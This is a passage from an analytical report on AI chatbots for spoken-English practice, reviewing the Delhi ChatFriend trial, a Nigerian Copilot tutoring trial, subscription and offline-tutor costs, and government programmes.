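Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This is a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask learners whether a chatbot has improved their English. Learners know better than anyone whether they feel nervous, though they may understate it to please a teacher. They are much less reliable judges of their own progress, especially after a conversation in which the chatbot helped them a lot.

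### When the chatbot supplies the words

Live conversation usually demands more of a learner than asking for the answer to an equation. If a chatbot asks, "Why did you leave your last job?", the learner has to choose the words, put them in order and pronounce them within a few seconds. The chatbot can correct the sentence after the learner has attempted it. In that respect, an ordinary voice chat is more like the tutoring version than the one that gave answers.

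The difference shrinks if the app displays a suggested reply, such as "I was looking for a role with more responsibility", and the learner reads it out. The learner practises pronunciation and may remember a useful phrase, but doesn't have to decide what to say or recall any words. The transcript would look excellent, but the same person might manage only "I want more... important job" in a real interview with no screen.

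Learners can also avoid this work before they start speaking. Hitokdana (2025), in *Students Perceptions of the Benefits and Challenges of Using ChatGPT*, cites concerns that many students now rely on AI-written scripts for oral presentations and discussions. The review covers 20 papers on ChatGPT and speaking, and over-reliance is one of its five themes. However, several of the 20 are also reviews, so although the theme appears in many papers, it may not come from many separate groups of learners. The concerns about scripts also don't show how using them affects students' speech.

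A beginner could benefit from hearing an unfamiliar phrase suggested by the app, repeating it and then using it in a new conversation. The danger is that suggestions stay on the screen after the learner no longer needs them. An app could hide them until the learner has tried to answer, then offer one word before a whole sentence.

Researchers could test this with a design like that of Bastani and colleagues' study in Turkey. One group would see a suggested reply before every turn, another would get hints only after trying, and a third would practise with no suggestions. All three would then talk with a stranger about a new topic, without a screen. If the Turkish results carry over to speech, the group with suggested replies would sound best during practice and worst in the final conversation.

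### Less conversation with people

In Wang and Li's survey, heavier AI users were more willing to speak to people, which gives some reason to doubt that chatbots replace human conversation. But they may not spend more time talking to people. Someone could feel ready to talk to a classmate and still choose the chatbot every evening because it's easier.

One of Mai and colleagues' students found ChatGPT more natural and comfortable than talking to friends, which might tempt a learner to keep using it instead of talking to people. But one of Miao and Hu's students of Spanish preferred real people because the interaction felt "more meaningful and vibrant". Neither comment shows how the student's habits changed, and none of these studies recorded how much learners talked to people before and after they started using a chatbot.

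The effect probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. A learner with no one to speak English to loses no conversation by using it, but a student who stops going to a weekly discussion group gets less practice in interrupting, dealing with misunderstandings and speaking in front of others, even if their total speaking time goes up. Researchers would learn more from a simple diary of who learners spoke to, and for how long, than from asking learners whether they feel too dependent on AI.

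These studies also didn't test whether learners stop practising when they lose access. Jia and colleagues' follow-up comes closest. In the ten weeks after the programme, the chatbot group's speaking score fell by 0.6 points out of 20 and the comparison group's by 0.3. Most of the gain remained, but Jia and colleagues don't report whether students kept using ChatGPT, found other ways to practise or stopped.

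Most of Guan and colleagues' chatbot users didn't practise with AI on their own once their sessions finished. They could have carried on, so the habit faded because they had no timetable, not because they lost the tool. A test of dependence would need to take the chatbot away from randomly chosen learners and compare how much they then practised speaking with how much they did before they had it. A drop below that earlier level would mean the chatbot had weakened an existing habit, while a return to it would mean the chatbot had given them extra practice for as long as they had it.

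## School trials and unequal access to practice

In the Delhi trial of the ChatFriend chatbot, researchers supplied the tablets, logged pupils in and stayed to fix problems. Even so, mishearing, delays and difficult English often made the chatbot hard to use.

### Six days in four Delhi schools

Shashidhara and colleagues worked with 23 pupils in grades 7 and 8 at four low-fee private schools, choosing them at random from those whose parents had agreed. They also interviewed six English teachers and five principals, including one principal from a fifth school. Each pupil talked to ChatFriend for 15 to 20 minutes on the first day and typically for 10 to 15 minutes on each of the next five days. The researchers in the room could encourage pupils but not correct their English or suggest answers.

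Before they started, 78% of the pupils were anxious about speaking English, mainly because they feared making mistakes or knew few words. On the first day, 36% of their utterances were three words or fewer, such as "Yes" or "Cricket". The table shows what changed for the 17 pupils who took part on at least five days.

| | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the pupil asked a question unprompted | About 36% | 65% |
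| Pupils speaking mainly English | 29.4% (5 pupils) | 76.5% (13) |
| Pupils speaking mainly Hindi | 64.7% (11) | 11.8% (2) |
| Pupils mixing the two | 5.9% (1) | 11.8% (2) |

These are large changes for about an hour of practice, but the study had no control group and no speaking test, so it can't show that anyone's English improved. Pupils probably became more willing to use the English they already knew, or got used to the tablet, rather than learning much new English in five days.

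Some pupils may also have given up on Hindi because ChatFriend sometimes misinterpreted or blocked Hindi questions, though it was supposed to accept them. Switching to English for that reason would still give them more English practice, but it wouldn't be a sign of confidence.

### What went wrong after the tablets arrived

ChatFriend misheard nearly all the pupils. It had most trouble with Hindi loanwords and with names, including those of friends, games and sports stars. Such names come up often when pupils talk about their best friend or favourite sport. It also misheard some Indian pronunciations, such as "school" with an extra vowel at the start.

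Delays or system errors affected nearly half the sessions and ended some early. About 35% of pupils needed someone to show them how to hold down the microphone button while speaking. Only 60% had ever logged in to an app such as Instagram or ChatGPT, and 20% had never logged in to any online service.

Pupils suggested a larger button that they could tap once. That would be easier to use, but unless they tapped again to finish, the chatbot would have to treat a set length of silence as the end of their turn, which could cut them off when they paused.

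The chatbot's own English was another obstacle. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text, ChatFriend spoke at a twelfth-grade level and the pupils at a second-grade level. The formula is

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

ChatFriend's turns averaged about 29 words. A turn of that length with 1.4 syllables per word scores about 12 if it is all one sentence, but below 5 if it is split into three. The high score therefore suggests that ChatFriend often spoke in very long sentences or that the calculation missed some sentence breaks. Teachers did complain about long messages with several clauses, and thought shorter sentences would help hesitant pupils.

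The formula was designed for written text, and the pupils' answers averaged only five words, which lowers their scores regardless of how much English they know. Their vocabulary is better evidence that they were beginners, since 85% of it was at A1, the lowest level on the European scale of language ability.

The developers had tried to prevent this mismatch by instructing ChatFriend to adapt to the pupil's grade, and one sample prompt specified short, simple words and sentences. The program already checked each reply for unsafe content before reading it aloud, so it could also have checked sentence length then and rewritten anything too long.

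Pupils produced only about 15% of the words in these conversations. Their teachers found the voice too fast and its accent unfamiliar, and pupils wanted to slow it down and choose a Hindi-accented voice. One principal warned that some pupils would "switch off the moment they cannot parse the audio."

### Pupils whose confidence rose and then fell

One researcher read the notes on each session and rated the pupil's mood from 1 (very negative or anxious) to 5 (very positive and confident). Three pupils quickly became confident and mostly stayed that way, four improved gradually and three stayed about the same. For another 11, an early rise gave way to frustration or to ups and downs. Two attended too few sessions to classify. (The paper's main text puts ten pupils in the group that rose and then faltered, but that leaves one of the 23 unaccounted for, and the breakdowns by gender and grade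 both give 11.)

In one example, a pupil started nervously but was replying excitedly by the third day. The note for the fifth day reads, "I wanted to end the conversation quickly because of misinterpretations". In another, a pupil replied confidently on the third day, then became irritated at the delays and asked questions about the conversation itself. If questions like "Can you hear me?" counted as questions from pupils, part of the rise from 36% to 65% could reflect trouble with the chatbot.

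Drops in mood often coincided with mishearing, delays or trouble with the microphone. Boredom and tiredness may also have contributed, and teachers had predicted that pupils would lose interest without games, pictures or jokes. Confidence rose and then faltered in five of the six grade 7 pupils but only six of the 17 in grade 8, which might mean that younger pupils need more help, though the groups are too small to be sure.

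A longer trial could randomly give some pupils a version of the chatbot with better speech recognition and a local backup for when the internet fails. If only the other pupils lost confidence, the technical problems would be the likely cause.

### Where to practise, and who sees the results

About 65% of the pupils wanted to use the chatbot at home, where classmates wouldn't hear them, and 25% preferred the classroom. Three of the five principals wanted to start in class and move practice home once pupils had a routine. Three of the six teachers favoured homework, two favoured lesson time and one wanted both. One teacher thought the syllabus was too full for classroom use, while another worried that homework would make pupils too dependent on phones.

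Pupils who practise at home may lack privacy. Most would have to borrow a parent's phone, and one grade 8 pupil planned to practise "on my dad's phone in the evening." They could practise only when the parent was home and didn't need the phone, perhaps in a room with the rest of the family. A teacher pointed out that pupils need a private space to speak without hesitation.

School practice would leave some pupils with very little time. One principal had two working computers for 40 pupils, and four of the five said teachers could spare only 30 minutes, three times a week. With both limits, each pupil would get

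$$\frac{2 \times 3 \times 30}{40} = 4.5 \text{ minutes a week}$$

If the chatbot did as much of the talking as ChatFriend, the pupil would speak for less than a minute. Pair work would give them far more speaking time.

Pupils and schools also wanted different things from the conversations. Pupils liked talking freely and asked for more topics, including food, gaming and careers. All five principals wanted transcripts or a dashboard to show teachers and parents each pupil's progress. All six teachers expected this information to be useful, but only three were open to using the chatbot for assessment.

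Sharing every transcript with teachers could remove the chatbot's appeal for anxious pupils, since an adult would again be judging their mistakes. Teachers could also mistake the software's errors for the pupils' own. If the recogniser writes "go" when a pupil says "went", the dashboard will show a problem with the past tense. It would be fairer to keep practice conversations private, show teachers only how long each pupil practised, and use separate recorded tasks for assessment, with the audio available for a teacher to check.

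### Seven layers of access

Access to a voice chatbot has several layers, and any of them can stop a learner from practising.

| Layer | Evidence from India |
|---|---|
| Device | Only 57.2% of schools have working computers |
| Connection | Only 53.9% of schools have internet access, and one principal said it dropped at least twice a lesson |
| Price | Most pupils in the Delhi trial relied on a parent's phone, and few had a laptop or stable Wi-Fi |
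| Privacy at home | Pupils wanted to avoid being overheard but would share a family phone |
| Digital skill | A fifth of the pupils had never logged in to an online service |
| Recognised accent | ChatFriend misheard nearly all of them |
| Teacher support | Most principals could offer 90 minutes of staff time a week |

A learner needs every layer to work, so small gaps in each can exclude many people. If each of the seven layers worked for 90% of learners and the failures were unrelated, only 48% would have all seven ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). But the failures tend to affect the same people. A child without a laptop is more likely to have a poor connection, little experience of computers and no quiet room. More than 48% would then have everything they need, but the rest would often face several barriers at once, and removing one wouldn't help them much.

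*LLMersion* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the One Laptop per Child programme in Peru, which raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. A randomised trial in 318 rural schools found no measurable effect on maths or language scores after 15 months. Guo and colleagues argue that the programme lacked software that could do some of a teacher's work. The Delhi pupils had such software, at least in principle, but they still needed a reliable connection, simpler English and someone to show them which button to press.

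### A trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria

A much larger trial in Nigeria measured learning, though apparently not from speaking practice. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, randomly divided 1,328 first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools in Benin City into two groups. The 657 in the treatment group could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school to study English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4. The others had only their normal lessons.

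The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria* describes a programme in which pairs of pupils shared a computer to use Copilot. They began with a prompt from the teacher, who then walked around and kept them on task. The work covered grammar and writing. The paper doesn't describe pupils speaking to Copilot, and the final assessment was a multiple-choice test on paper. One pupil said the programme had helped with pronunciation, but nobody tested pupils' pronunciation.

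The treatment group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, which put its average pupil ahead of about 59% of that group. It also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own end-of-term English exam, which covered material from the whole year. This is good evidence that the programme as a whole helped. But the programme combined up to 18 extra hours of English, a chatbot and a teacher's guidance, and the trial can't separate their effects.

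In the treatment group, 36% of pupils missed the final test, compared with 50% of the others. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted conservatively for these absences. Leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample, but losing a third of a sample mainly makes an estimate less certain and doesn't usually halve it, so the programme may have worked much better at that school than elsewhere. *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that the World Bank's analysts later reproduced the published results from the data, which confirms the calculations but isn't a second trial.

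In the Nigerian trial, pupils gained at every level, but those from better-off families and those with higher earlier marks gained more. Many of the poorer pupils had little or no experience with computers. Pupils spent most of the first weeks creating accounts and learning to use the machines, so those who already knew how could start learning English sooner. Everyone then lost more time to power cuts and internet failures. In the Korean trial, by contrast, weaker learners seemed to gain more, though the evidence was limited.

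Schools also needed a computer lab to take part, which excluded those with the worst access. A voice chatbot could spare inexperienced pupils some typing, but it would have to understand their accents in a room with about 30 pupils talking at once.

Copilot was free, but the six-week programme cost about $48 per pupil, including developing the teaching materials. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full year would cost $124. They also calculate that the pilot's benefits, in higher future wages, were 161 to 260 times its cost. That ratio is probably too high, because the wage figures appear to be in dollars adjusted for Nigeria's low prices, while the costs appear to be in ordinary dollars. The researchers also assume that a gain from six weeks of tutoring will raise pupils' wages for 40 years.

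### What a subscription buys

Free versions of ChatGPT and other assistants let many learners try voice practice, but a cheap subscription may not give them much more of it. When OpenAI launched its low-cost Go plan in India in August 2025, NDTV listed the price as Rs 399 a month, compared with Rs 1,999 for Plus. For a hypothetical family living on Rs 20,000 a month, Go would cost about 2% of its income and Plus about 10%.

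Voice mode in ChatGPT Go has the same usage limits as in the free version, according to OpenAI's help page for its Indian promotion. Paying users get the larger GPT-Live model, so Go may provide a better conversation partner, but subscribing won't give learners more speaking time.

In 2026, OpenAI extended ChatGPT Go beyond India and the 170 other countries that already had it (*Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*). Indian users could also get a year of Go free (ICAI, *OpenAI Launches One-Year Free Access to ChatGPT Go for Indian Users*). Learners who took up the offer when it began in late 2025 are now reaching the end of their free year.

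Speak's plans show a different division. Both include role-plays and a pronunciation coach for English learners, according to Speak's *What’s the Difference Between Premium and Premium Plus?*. Premium limits personalised lessons, while Premium Plus makes them unlimited. Premium users also get only a single trial tutor call. In October 2026, Schenck reported these prices:

| Speak plan | Paid yearly | Twelve monthly payments |
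|---|---|---|
| Premium | $84 | $216 |
| Premium Plus | $165 | $480 |

A family that can't afford $165 at once for a year of Speak's Premium Plus plan would pay almost three times as much by paying monthly. De Simone and colleagues' wage calculations imply average earnings of about $2,800 to $4,500 per person in Nigeria. The plan would cost 4% to 6% of that if paid yearly and 11% to 17% if paid monthly. The actual shares would be considerably higher, because the earnings figures are adjusted upward for Nigeria's low prices and the subscription price isn't. A price that seems modest to an American can therefore be unaffordable in Lagos, though Speak may charge less in some countries.

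The app isn't always cheaper than a person, either. Guo and colleagues found online lessons with human tutors from $4 an hour, although many cost far more. At that lowest price, $165 buys about 41 hours, or 48 minutes a week for a year. A learner who practises less than that could hire a tutor for the same money, if a suitable one is available. Someone who wants to talk for an hour every day would pay far less for the app.

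### LLMersion, a tutor that works offline

LLMersion runs entirely on the learner's own computer, so learners pay no subscription and, after the initial download, no internet charges. The learner can open a document, hear the program read it aloud and then discuss it. The learner holds down a key to speak, and a small speech recogniser transcribes the words. The program then replies aloud, corrects grammar with an explanation in the learner's first language, and checks the pronunciation of individual sounds.

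Guo and colleagues designed it to run on a laptop costing about $227. They assume it uses 60 watts and that electricity costs 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American household price in 2024. An hour a day for five years would then cost

$$1{,}825 \text{ hours} \times 0.06 \text{ kW} \times \$0.165 \approx \$18$$

With the laptop, the total is about $245, compared with $1,200 for five years of a $20 monthly subscription. The paper's comparison with human tutoring is less fair because it assumes a price of $10 an hour, or $2,600 for five years of weekly one-hour lessons, although the paper also mentions lessons from $4. At that price, the weekly lessons would cost $1,040, less than the subscription.

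Cheap hardware also makes the conversation slow. A 40-word reply is about 53 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The slowest hardware Guo and colleagues considered, an $80 single-board computer, generates roughly four tokens a second. The learner would therefore wait about 13 seconds before the program began to turn the reply into speech. An entry-level laptop would take about half as long. These estimates come from other people's speed tests, not from measurements of LLMersion conversations.

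Shorter replies would help. A ten-word reply would take about three seconds on the slowest machine and would suit the Delhi pupils much better than one of 29 words. The program already instructs its tutor to keep turns short, but ChatFriend's example suggests that instructions alone may not be enough.

LLMersion could help a family that has a laptop but no reliable internet. It would help most of the Delhi pupils less, because their families had Android phones and the program runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. Installing it also requires typing commands. A small recogniser may have more trouble with accents than a larger one running online. LLMersion's dictionary supports only English and Chinese, and Guo and colleagues haven't tested whether anyone learns from using the program.

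A school could get around some of these limits by installing the program on a few shared laptops and keeping them charged. Pupils could then keep practising when the internet fails, but the school would still need staff who could install the software and a timetable that gave each pupil a turn.

### What governments have tried

Governments have started paying for AI tools and introducing them in schools, but few have published evidence on spoken English. The Nigerian programme, which Edo State's education officials supported, is the strongest trial of such tools in schools, but its pupils apparently didn't practise speaking.

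Malaysia is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). This may help young adults who already have a phone and a good connection, but it excludes schoolchildren and isn't specifically for English. Free Malaysia Today's *Former teacher builds RM300 AI robot for students* (2026) describes a local project for younger learners, a robot that Razali Hassan made to encourage pupils to speak English. A school might be able to afford one at RM300, but only a few pupils can talk to it at a time, as with a single teacher.

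In Thailand, more than 650 schools and universities use an AI speaking coach from the startup Edsy, according to The Story Thailand. That figure doesn't show how often pupils practise or how much they learn. Evidence from India is more encouraging, though it involves an older kind of technology. Shashidhara and colleagues cite a programme in 1,823 rural government schools that replaced a third of normal teaching with technology-aided lessons and improved results without intensive teacher retraining. Replacing part of a lesson may be more realistic than asking busy teachers to add to it.

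Taiwan has gone further towards what the Delhi principals wanted. Its education ministry added AI to its English speaking assessment system in early 2026 to give students instant feedback, according to a Taiwan News report quoted in Language Log's *AI teaches spoken English in Taiwan*. The system could give students useful practice if they can use it often and their scores don't count towards grades.

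Testing spoken skills can also further disadvantage students with less access to practice. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 16 million applicants to Chinese universities that examined the effects of adding a listening test to the entrance exam. Rural candidates fell by about two percentile points in English, and the gap between rural and urban students' access to college widened by roughly 30%. The study attributes this to urban students' better access to listening and speaking practice outside school.

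An automated speaking exam could widen such a gap if its software also misrecognised speech in rural accents. An education ministry could check for this before the marks counted by having human examiners score recordings from every region and comparing their marks with the software's.
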